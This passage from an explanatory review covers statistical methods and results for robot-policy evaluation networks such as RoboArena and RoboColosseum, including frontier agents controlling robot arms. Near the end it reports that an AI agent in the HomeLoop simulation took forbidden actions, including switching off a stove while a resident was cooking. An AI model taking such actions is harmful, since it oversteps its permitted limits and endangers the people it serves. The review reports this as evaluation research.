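$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + s_B/s_A} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}} = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

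The *logistic function* $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 88% for 2 and 12% for −2.

The model predicts results only from the difference in ability between two policies, so it can rank policies that were never compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, the odds multiply and A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Multiplying the odds is an assumption, and it fails if C is good at the tasks that A is bad at.

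To fit the model, a computer looks for the abilities that make the recorded votes most probable. It maximizes

$$\sum_n \ln \sigma(\theta_{\text{winner of } n} - \theta_{\text{loser of } n})$$

over all comparisons $n$. At the maximum, each policy's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If a policy has won more often than the model predicts, the computer raises its ability and tries again. With only two policies, one of which won 30 of 40 comparisons, the best gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

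The *Elo* system, used in chess, updates the same kind of ratings after every result. Each win moves points from the loser to the winner, and an unexpected win moves more. The updates are quick to compute, but the final ratings depend on the order of the results.

Ties need a separate rule. *RobotArena ∞* leaves them out of the fit, while other implementations count a tie as half a win for each side. Davidson's extension of the model gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the two policies are equally strong. RoboArena's leaderboard uses this extension, according to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026).

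### RoboArena's hidden task groups

Bradley–Terry assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues object that a task far too hard for both policies reveals little about which is better, and that a policy may be excellent at folding and poor at everything else. Their alternative assumes that every task belongs to one of several hidden groups. The chance that policy $p$ solves a task in group $t$ is

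$$q_{p,t} = \sigma(\theta_p + \psi_{p,t} - \tau_t)$$

where $\theta_p$ is the policy's overall ability, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of the group, and the offset $\psi_{p,t}$ is the policy's particular advantage or disadvantage in that group. Policy A wins if it solves the task and B does not. If the two succeed or fail independently, and a share $\nu_t$ of all tasks belongs to group $t$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t \, q_{A,t}\,(1 - q_{B,t})$$

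Nobody labels the groups. A procedure called *expectation-maximization* estimates them together with the abilities:

1. The computer starts with small random abilities and difficulties, offsets of zero and groups of equal size.
2. In the expectation step, it works out how likely each vote is to have come from each group. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and a vote for A has a probability of 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the other. The vote then belongs 80% to the group with 0.4 and 20% to the other.
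3. In the maximization step, it adjusts the abilities, offsets and difficulties to make the votes more probable, weighting each vote by these percentages. A penalty discourages extreme abilities and offsets.
4. It updates the group sizes and repeats the process until the abilities hardly change, or for at most 60 rounds.

The default is 60 groups. With seven policies, this means 420 offsets, 60 difficulties, 60 group sizes and seven abilities, or more than 500 quantities to estimate from 612 votes.

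The fit also leaves out the instruction and the images, and uses only which two policies were compared and the outcome. It therefore treats two votes for A over B identically, even if one came from a mug task and the other from folding a towel. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and each comparison can end in a win for either policy or a tie, so the whole data set reduces to 63 counts. With only these counts, the hidden groups can't correspond to recognisable kinds of task. At most, they can describe patterns that a single ability per policy can't, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Atreya and colleagues also describe a version that uses the progress scores, which give the fit more information.

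### When both policies succeed or both fail

Suppose two policies, A and B, each put the mug on the coaster 90% of the time. Both succeed in 81% of comparisons, both fail in 1%, only A succeeds in 9%, and only B succeeds in 9%. RoboArena's formula for a win covers only the last two cases, which add up to 18%.

The appendix by Atreya and colleagues adds a term for ties:

$$P(\text{tie} \mid t) = 2\,\nu_{\text{tie}}\sqrt{q_{A,t}(1-q_{A,t})\,q_{B,t}(1-q_{B,t})}$$

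The constant $\nu_{\text{tie}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. In the mug example, this gives ties a probability of 9%, so the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 27% instead of 100%. The formula also gives 9% for two policies that each succeed only 10% of the time, because swapping success and failure leaves the tie term unchanged. The model therefore treats a tie in which both policies succeed at an easy task the same as one in which both fail at a very hard task.

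$q$ therefore can't be read as a success rate. In the simplest case, with a single group and no ties or penalties, each vote contributes a factor of $q$ for the winner and $1-q$ for the loser. The best-fitting $q$ is then the share of votes that the policy won. Two evenly matched policies would both get 50%, even if they failed every trial and the evaluators voted on style. This simple case also doesn't account for the strength of the opponents. That matters fairly little in RoboArena, because random pairing gives all policies similar opponents in the long run.

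It is easy to correct the formula by counting only the comparisons in which exactly one policy succeeds. Without the offsets, the odds that A is the successful one are

$$\frac{q_A(1-q_B)}{(1-q_A)\,q_B} = e^{(\theta_A-\tau)-(\theta_B-\tau)} = e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$$

The difficulty $\tau$ cancels, which leaves the Bradley–Terry model. A hard task makes a decisive result rarer, but it doesn't change the odds of which policy wins when there is one. If policies differed only in overall ability and evaluators voted only on success, matched pairs would need no correction for difficulty. The hidden groups matter when policies have different specialities, or when evaluators choose a winner between two failed attempts.

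### RoboArena's test of its own ranking

Atreya and colleagues tested the method with seven policies at seven institutions, where evaluators made 612 paired comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 trials. The reference ranking ordered the policies by their average progress score across all these trials.

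The team used an earlier set of 17 fixed tasks, with 44 trials per policy, as an example of conventional testing. The table compares each method's scores with the reference.

| Method | Correlation with reference | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 17-task test | 0.69 | 13% |
| Elo on paired votes | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| Bradley–Terry on paired votes | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| Hidden task groups on paired votes | 0.98 | 1.8% |
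| Average progress in the paired trials | 0.98 | 1.1% |

The last column measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which uses the same measure to check a simulator, gives the formula

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\text{RankViolation}(i,j)$$

for $n$ policies. A violation is zero if two policies are in the right order, and otherwise equals the gap between their reference scores. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore costs little.

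The fixed test had only 44 trials per policy, compared with about 175 in RoboArena's paired trials. But when Atreya and colleagues drew smaller random samples from their data to match the number of trials, the paired method was still more accurate. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

The table is much weaker evidence for the hidden groups. Badithela and colleagues report average progress for the same seven policies from a slightly larger set of RoboArena trials. Six policies average between 35% and 46%, and the seventh, PG-Bin, averages 5%. On those figures, a method that gave the first six identical scores and put PG-Bin far below them would reach a correlation of 0.97, so the increase from 0.97 to 0.98 means very little.

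The reference ranking also favours the paired method because it uses the same tasks, scenes and evaluators as that method, whereas the fixed test used different ones. It even includes the 1,224 compared trials, which make up 29% of the total, so a lucky success in one of them raises a policy in both rankings. The overlap matters most for the last row of the table, where a close match was almost certain because the method averages a random part of the reference data.

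Atreya and colleagues can reasonably reply that they want to know how policies perform across varied tasks, and that hundreds of instructions in dozens of scenes represent that variety better than 17 fixed tasks. The experiment does show that the fixed test predicted performance on those varied tasks poorly, but how well the paired method predicts performance at places outside the network is still unknown. Researchers could use the existing data to answer part of that question, for example by ranking the policies with votes from four institutions and checking the result against trials from the other three.

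NVIDIA reports that the ranking on its leaderboard for RoboLab, the simulation benchmark, correlates strongly with RoboArena's scores. RoboLab uses different tasks, but NVIDIA researchers also helped build RoboArena, so this is only a partly independent check. Even though the rankings are similar, the gaps between policies can differ greatly. In one set of 420 simulated trials, π0 succeeded 27 times and the binning policy 24 times, while RoboArena's evaluators gave π0 about seven times as much average progress as the binning policy.

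### Rankings with unresolved places

Bradley–Terry always produces a complete ranking, even when the data can't support one. Badithela and colleagues compared the rankings that RoboArena's leaderboard method gives after 2,450 and 5,106 trials, and found that four of the seven policies changed places. When they included newer policies with very few trials, the method ranked some of them highly.

Their own method, AnyRank, ranks one policy above another only when the evidence is strong enough. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so 21 separate tests at 90% confidence would probably produce some wrong answers. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted 10% risk of error among all the pairs, but this leaves each pair with about 0.5% and requires many trials. AnyRank starts with a similar division, but once it has settled a pair, it reassigns that pair's share of the risk to the unsettled ones. It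 also directs new trials to policies whose order is still open, and an evaluator can stop at any time without invalidating the result. In the experiments, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer trials than a fixed division.

After 5,106 trials, AnyRank placed PG-Bin last and π0 second to last. It could not separate the other five at 90% confidence. Confidence in even this partial ranking may be slightly overstated, because AnyRank assumes trials are independent, but RoboArena's trials share sites and evaluators.

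Badithela and colleagues also describe one Bradley–Terry result as probably wrong. In a set of four policies, PG-Diff ranks above π0-FAST based on votes, but π0-FAST has the higher average progress score. The vote-based ranking is an error if progress is the right measure, but evaluators vote on more than progress and may have preferred PG-Diff. A network should decide whether it wants to measure progress or evaluators' preferences before it calls either ranking incorrect.

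### RoboColosseum's Rasch model

RoboColosseum's Open Track uses the same kind of blind pair, but Nguyen and colleagues build their main ranking from the successes and failures of the two policies instead of the votes. They use the *Rasch model*, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for school tests. In a school test, the chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. Here the policies replace the pupils and the tasks replace the questions:

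$$P(\text{policy } p \text{ succeeds at task } t) = \sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t)$$

If ability equals difficulty, the policy succeeds half the time.

This model accounts for all four possible outcomes of a comparison, and their probabilities always add up to 100%, unlike those in RoboArena's formula. Two successes are evidence that the task is easy, and two failures are evidence that it is hard. However, the model ignores partial progress. It also gives each task a single difficulty for all policies, so it has no equivalent of RoboArena's offsets for policies with different specialities.

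Each of RoboColosseum's 5,699 comparisons used a different task. Each task's difficulty therefore has to be estimated from just two trials, whereas hundreds of pupils answer the same question on a school test. If both trials fail, the task may be hard or both policies may be poor.

Nguyen and colleagues use human judgement to help with this. The evaluator rates how difficult the task seems on a scale from 1 to 10. For a task with rating $k$, the model starts from the assumption

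$$\beta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \omega^2), \qquad \mu_1 < \mu_2 < \dots < \mu_{10}$$

The difficulties of tasks with the same rating follow a bell curve around a typical value $\mu_k$, with spread $\omega$. The ratings fix only the order of the typical values, and the model estimates the distances between them from the trials. A trial's results can also move the estimated difficulty of its task away from the typical value. When both policies fail a task rated 2, their estimated abilities drop, but they hardly change when both fail a task rated 10.

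The results may influence the difficulty ratings. Evaluators record the ratings along with the votes and progress scores, and someone who has just watched two policies fail may rate the task as harder than they would have before the trials. The model would then attribute too much of the failure to the task's difficulty instead of to the policies. Asking for the rating before the first trial would prevent this.

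For the leaderboard, Nguyen and colleagues convert each policy's estimated ability $s_p$ to a scale that chess players will recognise:

$$R_p = 1500 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, s_p$$

One unit of ability equals about 174 points, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The conversion doesn't change the order of the policies.

### Choosing the next pair

RoboArena picks pairs at random. This is simple and fair, but it spends many trials on pairs whose order is already clear. RoboColosseum starts with a round of comparisons to get a rough ranking and then favours pairs about which another comparison should reveal the most. The method comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models. The probability of choosing pair $a$ is proportional to

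$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times the pair has already met and $\hat\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of its results. The expression is the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after one more comparison. If two pairs have the same variance, and one has met 9 times and the other 99 times, the model is about 34 times as likely to choose the pair with 9.

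Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with uniform sampling over 200 runs. The method matched about 90% of the pairwise orders in the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while uniform sampling needed roughly 1,000. The advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. Saving about half the comparisons matters for a network whose evaluators have to build a scene for each one. However, when pairing isn't random, raw win rates become misleading because some policies are paired with stronger opponents than others, so the ranking relies more heavily on the statistical model.

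### Agreement between halves of the network

To test whether different sites would have produced the same ranking, Nguyen and colleagues randomly split RoboColosseum's sites into two halves, fitted the Rasch model to each half separately and compared the results. They kept all comparisons from a site in the same half and repeated the procedure with many different splits.

| Robot type | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation between halves |
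|---|---|---|
| Franka | About 85% | 0.82 |
| Two-armed YAM | About 85% | 0.82 |
| SO-101 | 59% | 0.30 |

Eight systems form 28 pairs, so the halves typically disagree about the order of four pairs on the Franka and the YAM. On the SO-101 they disagree about 11 or 12, not far from the 14 expected if both orders were random.

Each half-ranking uses only about half the data, so the full rankings should be more reliable than these figures suggest. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, turns a correlation $r$ between halves into $2r/(1+r)$. It gives roughly 0.90 for the Franka and the YAM and 0.46 for the SO-101, so the SO-101 ranking deserves little trust for now. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the amount and distribution of the evidence. The policies may also be closer in ability on this arm, which would make them hard to rank even with a good test.

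The halves share an organisation, a set of instructions and a pool of operators. If those operators tend to choose tasks that suit certain policies, both halves will contain the same bias and agree anyway. RoboArena could run a tougher version of this test by comparing its institutions, although seven institutions don't allow many divisions.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how many comparisons the combined ranking needs. They drew random subsets of the data, ranked the eight systems from each subset and checked the result against the ranking from all 5,699 comparisons. On average, 1,123 comparisons reproduced 90% of the pairwise orders, and 4,755 reproduced 95%. Results varied considerably between subsets of the same size.

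These numbers describe how quickly the ranking approaches the one based on all 5,699 comparisons, which it must match once every comparison is included. A subset of 4,755 comparisons contains 83% of the full data, yet its ranking still reverses one or two of the 28 pairs on average. Those pairs are probably close to a tie. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure stability relative to their own full ranking. They had no outside ranking to check it against, so a systematic error in the choice of tasks could persist however many comparisons were added.

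### What a rating gap means for success

Suppose one policy's ability is 0.5 higher than another's. On RoboColosseum's scale, the gap is 0.5 × 174, or about 87 points. Given a task's difficulty, the Rasch model gives the expected results. In the table, the hard task's difficulty is 3 units above the weaker policy's ability, and the easy task's difficulty is 1 unit below it.

| | Hard task | Easy task |
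|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy succeeds | 4.7% | 73% |
| Stronger policy succeeds | 7.6% | 82% |
| Both succeed | 0.4% | 60% |
| Both fail | 88% | 5% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 12% | 35% |
| Stronger policy's share of these decisive results | 62% | 62% |

The stronger policy wins 62% of the decisive comparisons on both tasks, the rate the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a gap of 0.5. Hard tasks produce only a third as many decisive comparisons as easier ones, so a network whose evaluators mostly choose hard tasks needs more comparisons overall to establish the same order.

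The same 87-point gap can separate two policies that nearly always fail or two that usually succeed, so a buyer can't judge from a policy's rank whether it is usable. The policy at the top of a leaderboard may fail twelve times out of thirteen on the buyer's task. Even on the easy task, the stronger policy fails almost one time in five, and it would need a rating about 540 points higher to succeed 99% of the time.

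## What the networks have measured so far

The best policies now succeed in most trials of short household tasks when they have been trained on the exact task. Without that training, no system in the largest test succeeded in more than 13% of trials for any kind of task. Most policies still fail at long or precise tasks even after training.

### New tasks without extra training

The newest results come from RoboColosseum's Open Track, in which systems get no demonstrations of the task. Evaluators ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. The five VLAs had trained on a general collection of recordings for each robot type. The three frontier agents, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, ran as their makers released them.

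An agent controls an arm very differently from a VLA. It receives camera images, the joint angles as numbers and the instruction, and outputs one target position for all the joints. A server checks the target against the joint limits and moves the arm there. The agent receives new images only after the arm has moved, so it cannot correct a movement halfway through. It has at most 30 such turns per trial.

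The agents did slightly better than the VLAs on average. Nguyen and colleagues compared an agent with a VLA 901 times, running both on the same task each time. The agent made more progress in 394 comparisons and the VLA in 265, with 242 ties, and the agents' average lead was 5.3 percentage points of progress. Against their VLA opponents, Claude Opus 5.5 led by 12.1 points, GPT-6 Astra led by 11.0, and Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5. GPT-6 Astra has the highest rating of all eight systems on the Franka, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest on the SO-101 and the two-armed YAM.

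A policy can make more progress than its opponent without finishing the task. MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in all six categories of task, from moving objects to folding cloth and using tools. Its expected score against an average system ranged from 58% to 77%, but its success rate was only 6% to 13%. MolmoAct2 may also have had a small advantage because several of RoboColosseum's researchers helped to build it, and the general training data for the SO-101 and the YAM came from the MolmoAct2 project. Blind comparisons can't correct for training data that suits one policy better than another.

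The systems succeeded far less often on harder tasks. They succeeded in 30.7% of trials on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%. The true decline may be less steep if the results influenced the difficulty ratings.

An overall success rate also depends heavily on which tasks evaluators choose. No system exceeded 13% in any category, so tasks rated 1 to 4 made up at most about two-fifths of the trials. Evaluators who chose easier tasks would have measured a much higher success rate for the same systems.

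### After 100 demonstrations

Scores were much higher in RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, which had five tasks per robot type, with 100 demonstrations and 25 trials per task. The agents did not take part, so the study can't show whether they would still outperform VLAs fine-tuned on the tasks.

| Average success rate | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
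| SO-101 | 77.6% | 82.4% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka | 84.0% | 42.4% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| Two-armed YAM | 93.6% | 20.0% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| G1 humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the YAM, π0.5 succeeded in at least 24 of 25 trials on each of four tasks: sweeping up tissues, putting a cup in a drawer, taking a bowl out of a microwave and clearing a table. It stacked paper cups in 18 of 25 trials. The humanoid's tasks, such as carrying a box or hanging up keys, involved much longer sequences of movements, and most required walking.

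Other policies did very well on some tasks and failed others completely. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a holder. MolmoAct2 put the marker in the holder 22 times but never opened the drawer. Policies also failed at different points in the same task. When closing a laptop, MolmoAct2 lowered the lid almost all the way in 24 of 25 trials but shut it in only seven. G0.5 started to lower the lid every time but did not get it halfway down in 24 trials.

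These scores apply only to places the policies had trained in, because the demonstrations came from the test sites. The Franka tasks took place in one office in Shenzhen, the humanoid tasks in homes in Malaysia, and most of the other tasks on a university campus in Singapore. RoboColosseum also has robots in the United States and the United Kingdom, but Nguyen and colleagues describe trials only in Singapore, Malaysia and China.

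### Rankings across robot types and tracks

A policy's rank on one robot type barely predicted its rank on another. GR00T N1.7 came first on the SO-101 but fourth on the Franka and the YAM. π0.5 came first on the Franka and the YAM but fourth on the humanoid, by progress score.

Nguyen and colleagues measure this agreement with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. Suppose $m$ robot types each rank $n$ policies, $R_i$ is the sum of policy $i$'s ranks, and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. Then

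$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

The sums are 8 for π0.5, 11 each for GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, 14 for LingBot-VLA v2 and 16 for G0.5, with an average of 12. This gives $W = 12 \times 38/(16 \times 120) = 0.24$.

The paper calls this weak agreement, but four random rankings would give a $W$ of 0.25 on average. Leaving out the humanoid, on which no policy succeeded, raises $W$ to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings. There may be some agreement between the arms' rankings, but five policies are too few to establish it.

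The robot itself may not be the main reason for the differences, since each robot type had its own tasks and was mostly tested in its own location. The team also trained GR00T N1.7 differently on the SO-101, where it followed the developer's default and left the part of the model that processes images and text unchanged. On the other robots, it trained the whole model. This may partly explain why GR00T ranked first on the SO-101.

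The two tracks also ranked the VLAs differently. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

| Robot type | Rank correlation between tracks | Pairs of policies in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | −0.20 | 4 of 10 |
| Franka | −0.40 | 3 of 10 |
| Two-armed YAM | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |

In total, 13 of 30 pairs kept their order, fewer than the 15 expected by chance. On the Franka, π0.5 was last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second to last. The SO-101 result means little because the Open Track ranking for that arm is unreliable, but the Franka ranking was fairly consistent between sites.

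One possible explanation is that some policies learn quickly from demonstrations but cope poorly with unfamiliar tasks. However, the tracks also differed in their tasks, ranking measures and versions of each policy. The Open Track versions had trained on general data for the robot, whereas fine-tuning started from the developers' base models. The results after fine-tuning are therefore more relevant to a buyer who plans to collect demonstrations, and the Open Track results to one who wants a robot to handle new requests.

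### Harder tasks and earlier results

RoboDojo's results are much lower, although its policies also trained on 100 demonstrations per task. On 3 July 2026, π0.5 led ten policies with 23 successes in 180 real trials, or 12.8%. InternVLA-A1 followed with 7.2%, and DM0 never succeeded. Expert operators who steered the same robots by hand succeeded every time, so the arms can physically do the tasks.

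These tasks include assembling food, inserting a charger and packing a backpack. Chen and colleagues also trained one model per robot type to do six tasks, while RoboColosseum's team trained a separate model for each task. π0.5 succeeded in 21.7% of trials on the Piper robot but only 3.3% on the Piper X, where the other nine policies failed every trial.

The leaderboard has changed since July. 齐 (2026), in *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时*, reported in August that Dexmal, the company that hosts RoboChallenge, had taken first place. A month later, Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026) named the company Simate as the leader. RoboDojo ranks simulated and real results separately, so the leader may not rank first on real robots.

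RoboChallenge published its first results in October 2025, covering 30 tabletop tasks with ten trials each. π0.5, trained separately for each task, had the highest success rate, listed as 42.67% in the summary table and 43.7% in the detailed one, a difference of three trials out of 300. π0 succeeded in 28.3% of trials, and Microsoft's CogACT in 11.7%.

Success rates varied greatly by type of task. Across all five entries, the average was 42% for simple picking and placing, 8% for soft materials such as cloth, and 5% for tasks in which the same image can appear at different stages. In one task of this last type, the robot had to press three coloured buttons in order. The policies computed each movement from the current image alone, so they had no record of which buttons they had already pressed, and none ever completed the task.

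π0.5 appears in all three networks after fine-tuning, which allows a rough comparison of similar tasks.

| Successes of π0.5 | RoboColosseum | RoboChallenge | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug or cup on a coaster | 25 of 25 | 9 of 10 | – |
| Stacking bowls | 23 of 25 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Opening a drawer | 20 of 25 | 4 of 10 | – |
| Sweeping | 25 of 25 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Plugging in a cable or charger | – | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

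π0.5 can reliably put a cup on a coaster with two different robots in two different places. The sweeping results differ far more than chance can explain. RoboColosseum's task was to brush two tissues into a dustpan, while RoboDojo's was to sweep up blocks, and the robots and training also differed. "Can sweep" is therefore too broad a description of what RoboColosseum measured.

RoboChallenge also tests *generalists*, single models that have to do many of its tasks. In October 2025 the best generalist was a version of π0.5, which scored 17.67%. By February 2026 DM0 had reached 37.3%, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a third-party list of results. Newer entries may since have passed it. DM0 also failed all 180 of its trials on RoboDojo, where Chen and colleagues report that it often moved erratically. They trained the version they tested themselves,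 so the failure may come from their training set-up rather than the model's design.

RoboArena has grown since its 2025 study of seven policies and 612 comparisons. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) describes a public release of the network's trials up to 3 February 2026, and Badithela and colleagues analysed 5,106 trials. Of the four policies that also had results in the RoboLab simulator in April 2026, π0.5 had the highest RoboArena rating, followed by π0-FAST and π0. Later rankings need more caution because the maintainers found some evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures (Pertsch, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, June 2026).

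### Two simulated tests of frontier agents

Two recent tests of frontier agents produce their rankings in simulation, although their names suggest real robots. *Robots' Last Exam*, released on 28 November 2026, tests whether models can complete whole jobs, such as making milk tea or running a till. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports results for nine models on 16 such jobs. When the models controlled a pair of free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When they controlled a simulated two-armed mobile robot, which has limited joints and reach, none of the nine completed any.

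Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly half of the 80 separate steps when each began from a correct starting state. In a whole job, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so badly pressed ground coffee can spoil the drink several steps later. Each model attempted each job only once, so the exact order of the top models is uncertain.

The researchers also compared the simulator with a real two-armed ARX robot on three tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs, which the researchers tuned in simulation and then ran unchanged on the robot. The programs succeeded in 85.6% of real trials, and each task's success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is evidence that the simulator models the physics of those three tasks reasonably well. The comparison can't show whether the exam ranks models correctly,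 because only one model wrote the programs.

*RoboColiseum*, a different project from RoboColosseum, is a simulation platform with 78 tasks. According to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 in October 2026 and GPT-6 Astra 75.99, just behind two specialised robot policies. In trials that don't count towards the ranking, the developers also tried GPT-6 Astra on a real robot, where it stacked blocks but could not finish a complicated folding task.

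The agents were good at following instructions and judging positions, but on general manipulation they scored 39 to 47 out of 100, compared with 63 to 66 for the specialised policies. On RoboColosseum's real robots, two of the three agents did better than the VLAs. One likely reason for the difference is that teams can train their policies on RoboColiseum, while RoboColosseum's Open Track forbids training for the task.

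### How well simulated rankings match real ones

Several groups have checked whether a simulator puts policies in the same order as real robots do.

| Simulator | Real results | Policies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | RoboArena's leaderboard | 4 | 1.00 |
| RoboWorld | RoboArena's leaderboard | 8 | 0.97 |
| RoboDojo's simulator | RoboDojo's real robots | 10 | 0.58 |

The figure for RoboDojo is calculated from its two published sets of average scores. It is the lowest of the three, but it probably understates how well a simulator can do, because the real tasks were different from the simulated ones.

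RoboLab's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random ranking of four policies would match one time in 24. The correlation between the scores themselves was 0.68, although *RoboLab* compares success rates with Elo ratings, and the two need not rise in proportion.

The four policies also succeeded in only 3% to 28% of RoboLab's trials. NVIDIA now lists the agent AMP1 in first place with 86.0%, followed by SenseNova-RoboRSI with 57.1%. Agreement among four much weaker VLAs gives little reason to expect AMP1 to be as far ahead on a real Franka. For example, an agent may exploit precise simulated depth images well but do worse with a noisy camera.

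*RoboWorld* (2026) comes much closer to repeating RoboArena's trials. Its simulator is a neural network that generates the camera images a policy's movements should produce. Each simulated trial starts with the first images and the instruction from a real RoboArena trial, and GPT-4o scores the result. Testing all eight policies took about 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Agreement with the real leaderboard improved as the trials covered more tasks and scenes.

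A correlation of 0.97 makes RoboWorld promising for choosing which policies to test in real trials. But it can't rank closely matched policies, because RoboArena's data were not enough to rank five of its first seven. It is also unclear whether the method would work as well in places that RoboArena's evaluators have never photographed.

*RobotArena ∞* builds its simulated scenes from videos of real robots. Its developers have compared simulation with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, which they rebuilt in both. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded in both versions, while Octo tried to grasp the carrot and failed in both. *RobotArena ∞* acknowledges that a proper comparison would require physically recreating many of its scenes, which is the work the simulator is meant to avoid.

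## Trials in homes and public places

Testing a robot in a home includes conditions that no shared test stand reproduces, but it gives up much of the control that makes scores comparable. In a laboratory, a mug is placed on a table in front of the robot, but in a home it may be behind a closed door, on a carpet that the robot can't cross, or in the hand of someone who is still drinking. Residents also move furniture, invite guests and want privacy, and few of them could repair a robot.

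### What changes when people live at the site

*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) reports on families who lived with a mobile robot that reminded them of their routines. Navigation failures frustrated five of the families. The robot had trouble with carpets and multi-level homes, and it failed when someone moved its charging dock or something blocked a hallway. In one home, a closed door led it to misjudge how messy the floor was. Most network trials would not reveal such problems, because an evaluator first puts the objects within the robot's reach.

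The robot was also present at moments nobody would have planned as a test. One participant recalled it coming over during a family argument and telling a joke to lighten the mood. Another, who worked from home with confidential client information, put the robot into privacy mode during the day. This precaution is sensible, but it means a home test may collect little data when residents least want a robot around.

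Consent is harder to obtain in homes and public places than in a laboratory. An adult who signs up for a test can agree to the robot's cameras, but visitors have not signed up, and a parent has to decide for a child. Researchers cannot ask every passer-by in a food court for consent.

A policy's behaviour can also change from one home to the next. *HomeLoop* (2026) measures this in simulation, where an AI agent controls a robot and the home's connected devices. In ten homes other than the main test house, an agent using the model Gemma 4 31B completed 73 of 174 combinations of home and task, or 42%. If it had done as well as it did on the same tasks in the main test house, it would have completed 105, or 60%. A scripted program completed all 174, so the tasks were possible in every home.

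The agent also took forbidden actions in 15 runs in the other homes, after taking none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the task applied, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. Each combination had only one run, so chance may explain some of the drop in successes, but it is unlikely to explain the same mistake in seven homes.

### Research trials in unfamiliar homes

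In early home trials, researchers trained the robot in each new home. Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *On Bringing Robots Home*, tested a system called Dobb·E on 109 tasks in ten homes in and around New York. For each task, a person recorded about five minutes of demonstrations with a cheap grabbing stick that held an iPhone. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy for about 15 minutes. The robot succeeded in 81% of its attempts.

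A year later, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues skipped the training in each home. Their *Robot Utility Models* (2024) are five policies that each do one job, such as opening drawers or picking up paper bags. The policies succeeded about 90% of the time in places not used for training. That figure includes retries, because a general AI model checked each attempt and triggered another if it had failed.

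In 2025, the developers of π0.5 tested longer chores by having robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in three homes that were not in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues note that π0.5 combines data from several kinds of robot with data from the web to help it work in unfamiliar homes.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) continues the work on single-job policies. It reports tests of picking, opening and closing in unseen environments, with ten trials for each combination of scene and object. Each picking policy had 250 trials across 25 combinations, and each opening or closing policy had 100 trials across ten. If the outcomes of trials of the same combination had a correlation of 0.3, the 250 picking trials would provide about as much information as 68 independent ones.

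Three outside institutions also evaluated the policies, which guards against developers unintentionally favouring their own work. In the developers' main tests, however, a person specified where the robot should make contact with the object, because the researchers wanted to test the movement separately from finding the right spot. These success rates therefore don't measure whether a robot can find a drawer handle, which it would have to do in a home.

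### Hired evaluators in libraries and food courts

RoboColosseum runs blind comparisons outside the laboratory, at sites that include homes, dormitories, libraries, food courts, parks and factories. The SO-101 and the two-armed YAM stand on trolleys, so evaluators can wheel them to any suitable table. In one task, set in a university dining hall at three in the afternoon, the SO-101 has 25 seconds to remove a screwdriver from a box.

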